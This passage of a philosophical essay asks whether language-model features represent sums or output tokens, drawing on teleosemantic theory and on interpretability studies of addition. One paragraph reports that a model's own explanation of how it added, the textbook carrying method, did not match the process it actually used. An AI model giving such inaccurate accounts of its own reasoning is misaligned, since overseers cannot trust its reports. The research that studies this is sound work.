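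A possible reply is that patterns inside language models match patterns in the world. For example, words for similar colours produce similar activity. Williams thinks this is not enough, because words for similar colours also tend to appear in similar sentences. The model may rely only on the match with word use, and the match with the colours may be a side effect. Like Shea, Williams requires that later processing respond to the relation between the internal states, and that success depend on how closely that relation matches the one in the world.

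Some evidence suggests that models meet the requirement about processing. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that models answering a question about Poland's capital add a particular vector to their activity, which changes the answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector while a model was processing China tended to move its answer towards "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases.

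Whether the success requirement holds depends on the model's task. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, that few people have heard, and that nobody retrains the model. Most people still complete "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw", and so does the model. The model now fails if its task is to name the capital, but it still succeeds if its task is to produce the most probable next token.

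Williams uses training history to choose between these tasks, following Shea's idea that success is whatever feedback has stabilized. In pretraining, the feedback depends on the probability the model gave to the actual next token. It does not depend on whether the text is true or coherent, so pretraining stabilizes probable continuations, even false or incoherent ones. Many models then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its ratings guide further training. If developers ask the raters to prefer honest and helpful answers, a false answer loses because it is false, so this training can stabilize answers that are appropriate in meaning, including true ones.

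Knowing the whole model's task does not tell us which correspondence it uses, because more than one mechanism can produce probable text. A purely pretrained model might represent the real capitals as an intermediate step and then adjust its output to the writer, giving a wrong but more probable answer if the context suggested that the writer was bad at geography. Or it might rely directly on which city names tend to follow which country names.

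Williams proposes an experiment to distinguish them. Researchers would adjust the arrangement of a model's internal states in one layer to match more closely either the real relations between countries and capitals or the statistics of the words. The adjustment that improved performance more would show which correspondence the model uses. The experiment requires the two structures to differ, and Williams suggests that text may pair Australia with Sydney, or Nigeria with Lagos, more often than with their real capitals. Better performance means more probable tokens for a pretrained model and more appropriate and truthful answers for a model trained on preferences.

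The closest existing experiment that Williams discusses falls short on both counts. Chen and colleagues found internal directions that seemed to encode latitude and longitude. When they pushed a model's activity away from the right coordinates, it became worse at naming the country a city is in. But their models had only been pretrained, so Williams thinks they should have measured the probability of the answers instead of their truth. They also did not compare this effect with the effect of changing the match to word statistics.

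For sums, the competing structures would be the true sums and the usual continuations, which rarely differ. The exceptions include sums where writers often forget to carry, and "2 + 2 = 5", which is common in text because of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Williams's test could use such cases, but there would be far fewer of them than for capitals.

### Feedback or imitation

The argument from training history assumes that pretraining is the kind of learning that gives a system functions. Shea excludes learning by watching others, and learning from what people have written, as a language model does, looks like the same thing.

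In pretraining, the model's output affects only the updates to its weights. If the model gives 85 most of the probability after "36+59=", it still makes its next prediction from the text as written, where the answer is 95.

But all this is also true of the adding network, which learned from answers someone else supplied and whose output affected only its weights. If training on a table counts as feedback because each correction depends on the network's own output, training on text should count for the same reason. Training on text is more like the way a young zebra finch learns to sing. The finch memorizes an adult's song, then practises for weeks, correcting its own song against the memory. It is imitating, but it also learns from feedback on how well it imitates, unlike a child who sees someone wave and waves back.

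If this is right, pretraining stabilizes an outcome even though it is imitation. Because it is imitation, that outcome is the continuation the writer would give, including the writer's mistakes.

Even if pretraining is only imitation, the model's answers could get a function in another way. A model's "95" meets Kingsbury's conditions for being a copy of the sums in its training text. It is the same token, the text helped cause it, and it would have been different if the writers had written something else. If copies can inherit functions, as Millikan holds for words, the model's "95" could inherit the function of stating a sum. This applies only to the output, because the writers had no counterpart of the model's internal features for those features to inherit a function from.

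### Whether prediction can make a feature represent the world

*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod 2024) also separates outputs from internal states, by distinguishing theories of how mental states get their content from theories of how words get theirs. Grindrod thinks it implausible that language models are sources of mental content, but argues that their outputs are meaningful because they draw on a language that already exists. On this view, the model's "95" can mean ninety-five even if no feature inside the model represents anything.

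Grindrod is responding to Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), who think in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that a model's internal states can represent things outside text. They set two conditions. A state must carry information about something in the world, possibly through a long causal chain, and training must have selected the state because carrying that information helped. They think text provides the information, because people who live in the world wrote it, and they look for the selection mainly in later training. In a more recent post about the paper, they argue that training a model to be factually accurate makes success depend on how the world is. They conclude that states that help the model give true answers persist because of what they carry information about, and so acquire functions that involve the world.

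They suggest more tentatively that prediction alone may be enough in formally constrained domains, such as board games. Addition also follows strict rules, so it may be one of these domains. The best-known evidence comes from Othello. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes a model that learned the game only from lists of moves. Researchers could read the state of each square from the model's activity with an error rate of 1.7%, and when they edited that activity, the model's predicted moves changed to match the edited board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later tested seven language models and concluded that they too had learned the board layout.

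Othello differs from addition in two ways that weaken the comparison. First, many moves are usually legal on one board, so a feature for the board is easy to distinguish from a feature for the next token. After "36+59=", by contrast, the sum is also the correct next token, as in the adding network. Second, the rules of Othello determine which moves are legal, but a writer can put a wrong sum, such as 85, after "36+59=".

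Goldstein and Levinstein are more permissive and count the reduction of the loss as selection. They don't think it matters that gradient descent changes weights in a chosen direction while mutations are random. To the objection that training to predict the next word wouldn't lead a model to represent the world, they reply that tracking the world could help with prediction, just as some grasp of physics would help to predict a physics textbook. Adding would similarly help to predict a page of sums.

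This makes it plausible that pretraining produces features that track sums, but it helps less in deciding what those features represent. Goldstein and Levinstein say that a weight configuration gets its function from its role in reducing the loss, and features that track sums and features that track the usual next token can both reduce it.

In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory holds that embeddings, the vectors that stand for individual words, describe facts about the contexts in which words appear. They are also what Millikan calls pushmi-pullyu representations, which both describe and direct. On this view, the embedding of "36" would describe where "36" occurs in text, such as in ages, prices, page numbers and sums. It would resemble the embedding of "37" because the two occur in similar places. A regular arrangement of number-word embeddings would reflect regular differences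 in how people use the words, and would not show that the embeddings represent numbers.

An embedding of this kind is the same wherever its word appears, but the activity after "36+59=" depends on the whole line. One could extend Mallory's claim to say that this activity describes what usually comes next in such a context. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (ICML 2026) defends a similar view, that the features of pretrained models represent co-occurrence statistics.

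All these accounts except Grindrod's rely on the history of training. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes relying on use instead. If people deploy a chatbot to answer factual questions, answering them is its function, even if it learned only to predict text. A component's function is whatever it does to contribute to the system's function, even if nobody knows about it. The Romans did not know that minerals in their concrete formed plates that resisted cracking, but on this account forming those plates was the minerals' function. A model that people use as a calculator would therefore have the function of adding correctly, and a feature that helps by tracking sums would have the function of tracking them. But if a teacher used the same model to simulate pupils' mistakes, 85 could be a success. The function would also depend on what people intend, so any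 content based on it would be derived.

### How sums differ from capital cities

The Kraków case works because a fact can change before the text does. The sum of 36 and 59 can't change, so the correct answer and the best prediction can differ only if the text is wrong. If most people started writing 85, a pretrained model would have to predict 85 to succeed, even though the sum would still be 95. Giving the sum and predicting the text are therefore different tasks in arithmetic too.

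Sums also differ from coconuts because a model is not cut off from them. Poland's capital can't be worked out from the word "Poland", but the answer to "36+59=" can be worked out from the text itself. 36 and 59 make 95 in every text, so no internal state could carry information about that fact by making it more probable. A state can carry information about whether the two numbers in a particular text add up to 95. This depends only on the numerals in that text and the rules of addition, so the octopus could have this information without leaving the sea.

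Whether the sum explains the model's success depends on which sum it is. The answer to 2 + 2 appears many times in the training text. The prediction succeeds because writers usually put 4 after "2+2=", and the sum helps explain this only through its influence on what they write. By Shea's standard for UE information, the feature would represent what writers write, just as the frog's cell represents a fly and not a small dark thing.

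This reasoning is less convincing for long sums. There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, and most of them probably never occur as sums in the training text. Suppose "4836+7259=" is one of these, and a model correctly predicts that a new text continues with 12,095. Writers had no habit of putting this answer after these operands. The prediction succeeds because the writer added correctly and the mechanism the model formed on other sums gives the same result. Any description of writers' habits that covers sums nobody has written down, such as "writers follow the rules for adding numerals", is a description of addition.

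The sum helps explain why the model succeeds on new sums, as it did for unlabelled pairs in the adding network. This doesn't show that pretraining stabilized the task of giving the sum. When the writer is a careless pupil, a model succeeds by making the wrong answer, 85, more probable, and computing the sum may still have been a step towards that prediction.

Capitals are also an extreme case of geography, because a model has to learn each one separately. Distances between cities constrain one another, so a model could work out some from others. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* trained models on seven geometric tasks based on the coordinates of 5,075 cities. Different tasks led to different internal arrangements of the same cities, but training each model on several tasks made the arrangements more alike, even when the models shared no tasks.

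Varied text may similarly narrow down what number tokens could stand for. If a text contained only ordinary sums, every token could stand for double its usual number, so that 36, 59 and 95 stood for 72, 118 and 190, and the sums would still be true. Multiplication rules this out, because if every token stood for k times its usual number, "2 × 3 = 6" would mean 2k × 3k = 6k, which is true of a positive k only if k is 1. With enough correct sums and products, only one assignment of whole numbers remains, so the choice between 50 and 47 that the modular table left open does not arise. The tokens could still stand for either numbers or numerals, because the rules for calculating with decimal numerals match the behaviour of numbers exactly.

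### Rewards for checked answers

After pretraining, many developers train models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes a solution, the program compares the final answer with a stored one, and training makes that solution more likely if the answers match. DeepSeek used this method on mathematical problems as part of training its R1 model (2025).

If the reward in the invented example is 1 for answering 95 and 0 for answering 85, the expected reward is q, the probability of 95. The average gradient on the score of 95 is q(1 − q), which is never negative.

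| Probability of 95 | Average prediction loss | Average push from prediction | Expected reward | Average push from the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.171 | up 0.070 | 0.90 | up 0.090 |
| 0.97 | 0.135 | none | 0.97 | up 0.029 |
| 0.999 | 0.208 | down 0.029 | 0.999 | up 0.001 |

If 97% of the sums in the text are correct, next-token prediction stops adjusting the model once it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.97. Reward keeps pushing that probability towards 1, whatever the rate of mistakes in the text. It also removes the worry about imitation, because the model produces its own answer and the answer's success changes the model, much as food changes a pigeon's behaviour.

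Training on human preferences can have a similar effect. If most raters prefer 95 to 85, the network that learns their preferences will rate 95 higher, and maximizing that rating favours 95 every time, even if 3% of raters chose 85. Many developers limit this effect by adding a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model. But if most raters make the same mistake, training will favour the mistake. This fits the claim in *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* that later training redirects a model's representations towards human beliefs rather than the world.

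A program that checks answers depends on its stored answers, as the adding network depended on its table, rather than on a rater's beliefs about each sum. A wrong stored answer would train the model as consistently as a right one.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument about factual accuracy applies easily to these rewards. Features that formed during pretraining because they helped with prediction could persist because they help produce right answers, and would then acquire that function. The case is stronger when the reward has more to correct. If a pretrained model already answers two-digit sums correctly almost every time, the reward hardly changes how it handles them. The case is better for long sums and multi-step problems, which the model often gets wrong at first.

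Unlike the table for the adding network, some answer checkers accept any expression with the right value, so "95", "95.0" and "190/2" all earn the reward. These outputs consist of different tokens and share only their value. If training stabilizes all of them, it is natural to describe the outcome as "an expression equal to 95", and producing a particular token is only one way to achieve it.

This describes the outcome for the whole model but doesn't settle what any one feature tracks. A feature could still be specific to the token 95 while other parts of the model converted between forms. Williams's test could help, but for a model with this training it would have to count right answers instead of probable ones. The same feature might then turn out to track the usual continuation before the training and the sum after it.

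## Evidence from language models on sums and number tokens

With correct labels, each sum in the small adding network has exactly one output token, so a feature for the sum behaves the same as a feature for the token. In ordinary text, the two features can behave differently in three ways.

- One sum can have several outputs. 36 and 59 make "95" in a table and "ninety-five" in a novel.
- One output can occur without a sum. The token 95 also follows "Windows" and can end a year such as 1995.
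- Several sums can share an output token. Some language models split numbers into digits, and for them every sum from 90 to 99 starts with the token 9.

A feature that represents the sum should have the same activation before "95" and "ninety-five", be inactive before the 95 in "Windows 95", and have different activations for sums of 95 and 97 even when the next token is 9 for both. A feature that represents the output token should do the opposite in each case.

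### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three language models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98%. In each model, the activity at a number's token is roughly a combination of a part that grows steadily with the number and four circles, on which the numbers complete a turn every 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. For example, 95 is at position 1 on the circle of 2, 0 on the circle of 5, 5 on the circle of 10 and 95 on the circle of 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this pattern a generalized helix, because a steady rise combined with a circle makes a helix.

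One test of whether GPT-J uses the helix is patching, which copies activity from one run of the model into another. When the model is working on 20+59, replacing the activity for 20 with the activity for 36 should raise the score of 95, the answer to 36+59. In the layer where patching had the most effect, it raised the score of the new answer by 8.34 on average. Inserting only the values given by the helix formula raised the score by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a general-purpose summary of the activity and 3.09 for a formula built from powers of the number.

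Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the addition through GPT-J's layers. Attention, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies the helices for both operands to the last token. The MLP layers from 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and those from 19 onwards turn that helix into scores for output tokens. This resembles the Clock method of the small networks, although they could not isolate the trigonometric identities in GPT-J. In Llama-3.1-8B, the helix for the sum had less effect on the answers.

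The part of the helix that grows steadily has no counterpart in the modular network. It distinguishes the usual order of the numbers from the renumberings that the modular table allowed, but it contributes little, since the circles alone raised the score by 6.83.

The two stages in GPT-J suggest that the model first finds a sum and then chooses a token. But Kantamneni and Tegmark used only problems whose answers are single tokens, so a helix for 95 could equally represent the sum or the output token "95". Their experiments support the view that helices represent operands and sums, but don't rule out that the answer's helix represents the output token.

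### Where the periodic features come from

Training on addition does not always produce periodic features. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2-XL on addition alone, starting from random weights. The model developed no periodic features, and its answers were often off by one. They also trained the smaller GPT-2-small on addition, and it reached 100% accuracy on held-out sums with number embeddings from a pretrained model but stayed below 60% without them. Pretraining on text therefore gave the embeddings something useful that this training on sums did not.

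Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every pretrained model they examined, including older systems that only learn word vectors. The same peaks appear in counts of how often each number occurs in the training text, perhaps because people write round numbers so often. A peak therefore doesn't show that a model has learned anything about arithmetic.

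Their stricter test checks whether a simple classifier can read a number's remainder, such as its last digit, from the number's embedding. They scored the classifier from 0 (guessing) to 100 (always right). With embeddings from a transformer with 300 million weights, trained on 10 billion tokens of web text, the classifier scored 85 for the remainder after division by 10. An LSTM, an older type of network, had larger peaks, but the classifier scored close to 0 on its embeddings. They then retrained the transformer on altered versions of the text.

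| Training text | Score for the remainder after division by 10 |
|---|---|
| Original | 85.4 |
| At most eight number tokens in each passage | 77.2 |
| At most one number token in each passage | 45.0 |
| Numbers exchanged between passages | 28.8 |
| Every number replaced at random, keeping overall frequencies | about 0 |

When each passage had at most one number token, the text contained no sums in digits, yet the model still learned a good deal about last digits from the words around the numbers. This fits Mallory's view that an embedding describes the contexts in which a word appears. Allowing more numbers in a passage improved the score, but the extra information could have come from dates, price lists and page ranges as well as from sums. For the operands, then, the structure of number text explains much of the result, and next-token prediction makes the model learn that structure.

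Training on addition can produce the same features, depending on the form of the answers. Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on addition. In one version, the numbers had up to nine digits and each token held up to three of them, so every output token was a sum modulo 1,000, apart from carries. The embeddings then gave nearly perfect scores for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. In the other version, every operand and answer was a single token no larger than 999, and the embeddings differed from run to run, with scores near zero. Fu and colleagues point out that these single-token sums are the same under addition modulo 1,000 or modulo 1,111, so the objective doesn't favour any period. The numeral system also mattered, since the models learned remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15 in base 15 but none in base 16.

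Other researchers have found similar number codes in many models. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that wave-like formulas decode numbers from the activity of six models from three families, even when the numbers appear in ordinary sentences. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) recovered whole numbers from the embeddings of most models, with OLMo 2 32B as the exception. These findings all concern operands. They show that similar text leads to similar codes, but a shared code for 36 could represent the numeral "36". They also don't settle how a model represents the result of adding 36 and 59.

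### One sum with different outputs

Calendar questions most clearly separate the sum a model computes from its output. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as "what month is six months after August?" Llama adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. It does not move six places around a circle from August, even though it arranges the names of the months in a circle.

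Feucht and colleagues used patching to show this. For each type of question, they looked for a small set of directions in the model's activity that carried the result. At layer 18, copying the activity in these directions from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". The reverse patch, from "six months after August" into an addition problem, made it answer 14. Patches of this second kind gave the expected sum, or exactly 100 more, in over 60% of cases, and never made a month more likely. The directions also distinguished sums that lead to the same month, such as 3 and 15, which both correspond to March. Even when the model named the wrong month, as it did for twenty months after October, the patches showed in 63% of cases that it had found the right sum.

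The same small group of neurons does the addition in all these tasks. When Feucht and colleagues switched off 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's total, accuracy on ordinary addition fell from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the layer's other neurons instead reduced it only to 86%. Each of the 28 neurons responds with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and none has a period of 12, the number of months in a year.

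These results are good evidence that the features at layer 18 represent the sum. Their content can't be the next token, because that token is "February". The instruction "produce 14" doesn't fit either, since the model answers correctly only if it doesn't produce 14. The description "the sum is 14" fits both uses, and on Shea's account, the sum directly helps to explain why the answer is right. It remains open whether the features represent the sum as a number or a numeral, since people often write August as 8 or 08 in dates.

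The study also covers only one model, and changing that model's answers through the periodic features alone required making those features about ten times stronger than normal. The model can't reliably answer explicit questions about remainders modulo 12.

Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary of the same research, suggests that training produced a shared mechanism because a model has a limited number of weights, so the objective rewards using the same ones for related tasks. Weight decay favoured the trigonometric method over stored answers in the small networks for a similar reason. Nobody has tested this explanation on Llama by training it differently. The training text must also matter, because the model can use months in addition only if it has learned that August is the eighth month.

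Numbers written as words show less sharing. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested 13 pretrained models on 2,000 additions and subtractions, written in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Each prompt began with an example in the same format, which presumably led the model to answer in that format. Median accuracy was 87.4% for digits, 36.4% for English, 17.9% for Spanish and 6.8% for Italian.

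For each format, de Varda and colleagues located the 1% of units in the MLP layers that contributed most to the answers. They measured the overlap between two formats by dividing the number of units in both sets by the number in either. Digits and English words had an overlap of 0.145, so about a quarter of the units in each set were also in the other. Spanish words shared about 14% of their units with digits, and Italian words about 13%. Two random sets of the same size would share about 1%.

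The shared units seem to matter for accuracy. Models whose units for digits and English overlapped more were more accurate in English. A model was also more likely to solve a problem written in words when it relied more on its units for digits, and it almost always failed when it relied little on them. A unit that helps to produce both "66" and "sixty-six" is more likely to represent the sum than to represent either token.

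De Varda and colleagues identified the important units by comparing each problem with a version in which plus and minus were swapped, so these units may track the operation rather than the sum. They acknowledge that they do not know what the units compute.

The structure of the training text probably explains why accuracy varies so much, since long sums written in Italian words must be rare in it. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) also found that models calculate better with numerals in common scripts and formats.

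Other evidence suggests that a model can carry information about a number's size without using it. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports that one can read a number's approximate size from a model's activity, whether the number is written in decimal or scientific notation. But when asked which of two numbers in different notations was larger, the models were right only 50% to 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On Shea's theory, information that plays no part in a successful answer isn't content, so reading a sum from a model's activity would not by itself show that the model represents the sum.

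### The same output with and without a sum

Many sums in text have no plus sign. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the addition features of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a second network to imitate the model using 30 million features that are easier to interpret than neurons, and used it to trace which features influence which. They then checked the main steps by changing features in the model itself.

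For 36+59, Lindsey and colleagues found two sets of features working in parallel in a language model. One set estimates that the sum is near 92. The other computes the last digit, using a feature that responds when one operand ends in 6 and the other in 9. This feature activates another for sums ending in 5, and together the two sets give 95. When prompted to explain how it found the answer, the model output the textbook method of adding the units, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to give such explanations by imitating text, and learned to add by a different process.

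The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text without explicit addition. In one example, the model predicts the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. In another, an astronomical table gives a period that starts at minute 6 and probably lasts 38 or 39 minutes, and the model predicts that it ends at minute 45. To test the feature's role in the citation example, Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

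The pretraining objective is a good explanation of why this feature has so many uses. Citations, tables and timetables all contain numbers that a model can predict better by adding, and their outputs differ, so a feature that helps with all of them is not tied to one token. The feature's content is closer to the last digits of the operands than to their sum, because it responds to 6 and 9 but not to 7 and 8, which also make 15. The features it activates, which respond to sums ending in 5, are better candidates for representing the sum, or at least its last digit.

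Lindsey and colleagues also found a case where the model uses a sum without outputting it. Given "(4 + 5) * 3 ==", it correctly answers 27. The features for 4 + 5 normally push the model towards the output 9. When other features indicate that there is more to calculate, the 4 + 5 features also activate features that use 9 as an intermediate result. In this example, the sum has an effect inside the model that is different from the push to output 9, which supports the view that the sum is represented separately from the output token.

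The citation doesn't completely separate a token from a sum, because the year 1995 was still the result of an addition. A complete test would check whether the features for sums stay inactive on a 95 that no sum could explain, such as the one in "Windows 95". Lindsey and colleagues mainly examined text in which their feature was active, so we can't tell from their examples how often a token ending in 5 occurs without it. They estimate that their methods give satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose successful cases to present.

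The same digits can also have different roles in text. For example, 911 is one more than 910 but is also an emergency telephone number. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) asked six models to judge how similar pairs of numbers are, and found a tension between treating digits as numbers and as strings of characters. These judgements are outputs, so they don't show whether a model uses separate features for the two roles.

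### Answers spread over several tokens

When each digit is a separate token, a model can produce the first digit of a sum without having computed the rest. Kantamneni and Tegmark avoided this case and noted that Gemma-2-9B, which splits numbers into digits, must use additional steps to combine the digits.

A model may also process digits separately for other reasons. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, model each digit's value as a position on a circle, although Kantamneni and Tegmark consider the causal evidence for this limited. For addition and subtraction, *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits of the answer, and interventions showed that each group helps to produce its own digit.

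Such a group would most naturally represent a digit of the sum, such as "the tens digit of the sum is 9". In a model with one token for each whole number, this digit is neither the sum nor the output token. If the model writes one digit at a time, however, the digit is equivalent to the next token, and the same problem arises as in the small network. Either way, the decimal system explains the division into digits, much as the choice of base determined the periods in Fu and colleagues' experiments. *Modular Arithmetic* did not examine how a model combines the digits into a complete answer.

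Carries may help to show whether the whole sum is available early. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* describes a 2025 analysis in which models handled carries by a rule that uses only one further digit. This rule can fail for 147+255, where the hundreds add to 3 and the tens to 9. The units add to 12, which carries 1 into the tens and then 1 into the hundreds, giving 402. A model that uses only the hundreds and tens can't determine whether the first digit should be 3 or 4, so it does not yet represent the whole sum when it produces that digit.

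### Training on checked answers

Rewarding right answers could turn a feature that represents the usual next token into one that represents the sum, but the evidence suggests that such training changes arithmetic features only a little. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights on mathematical problems, rewarding it only if the answer was right and appeared inside the required markup. To compare the model before and during this training, they fitted one dictionary of 12,288 features to its activity at all stages, so that each feature kept the same direction throughout.

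Only about ten features changed substantially. The ones that became stronger respond mainly to paragraph breaks, mathematical markup, arithmetic operators and the start of new steps. After 600 training steps, 17.5% of answers earned the reward, up from 5%, and 53.3% used the required markup, up from 9.2%. Ignoring the markup, the proportion of right answers rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. In a further experiment with 2,000 steps, it rose from 30% to 40.8%.

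Du and colleagues also examined 29 school problems that a related model failed before the training but solved afterwards. They drew 64 answers to each problem from the model as it was before the training, and at least one answer to every problem was correct. The reward had made correct solutions more likely, but the model could already produce them.

They did find a small set of features that matter for arithmetic. Switching these off in the trained model reduced its accuracy on school problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, whereas switching off a set of formatting features changed it by less than one percentage point. Without the arithmetic features, the model still wrote solutions in steps but made mistakes with the numbers. These features also stayed active throughout the trained model's solutions but faded during the original model's.

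This partly fits the idea that features persist after such training because they help produce right answers. But Du and colleagues chose this set partly because its features had become stronger, so the result is weak evidence that the training strengthened arithmetic features in general. The dictionary also explains only about half of the variation in the activity, and the same tests on models with 3 and 7 billion weights were inconclusive.

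In one long run, the model's responses to its training problems shrank from about 205 tokens to 9, just enough to state the answer, while it still wrote full solutions to new problems. As in the small networks, a model could succeed on its training problems while behaving very differently on others.

None of this shows whether the arithmetic features track right answers or usual continuations. Researchers could help decide this by using Williams's test before and after the training to find which of the two correspondences improves performance. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) describes a useful tool for that comparison, a single dictionary trained jointly on a pretrained model and two versions of it, one trained on example answers and the other on rewards.

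### The cases nobody has tested

In this table, "gap" means that a study did not test the case.

| Study | One sum, several outputs | One output without a sum | Several sums, one output token | Content it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | gap | gap | gap | operand |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | gap | gap | gap | operand, and either sum or output token |
| Fu and colleagues | gap | partly: number features form in text without written sums | gap | operand |
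| Feucht and colleagues | 14 leads to "14" or "February" | gap | 3 and 15 both lead to "March" | sum |
| de Varda and colleagues | partly: digits and words share some units | gap | gap | possibly the sum |
| Lindsey and colleagues | 4 + 5 leads to 9 or, in a longer problem, to 27 | partly: a year that results from a hidden sum | gap | digits of operands, digits of the sum and output, in different features |
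| *Modular Arithmetic* | gap | gap | partly: separate groups of neurons for each digit | digits of the sum |
| Du and colleagues | gap | gap | gap | undecided |

Researchers could use existing methods to test whether the features that carry a sum of 95 in "36+59=" are also active when a model predicts 95 without adding. They could measure these features just before the 95 in "Windows 95". If the features are inactive there, their content is not simply the token 95. If they are active, patching could show whether they help to produce the token.

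Gemma-2-9B would be a suitable model for studying different sums that share an output token, because it writes numbers one digit at a time. The answers to 36+59 and 36+61 both start with 9, so the token after the equals sign is the same. If the activity at the equals sign already distinguished 95 from 97, and copying it from one problem to the other changed the second digit of the answer, the model would be using information about the sum that the next token doesn't contain.
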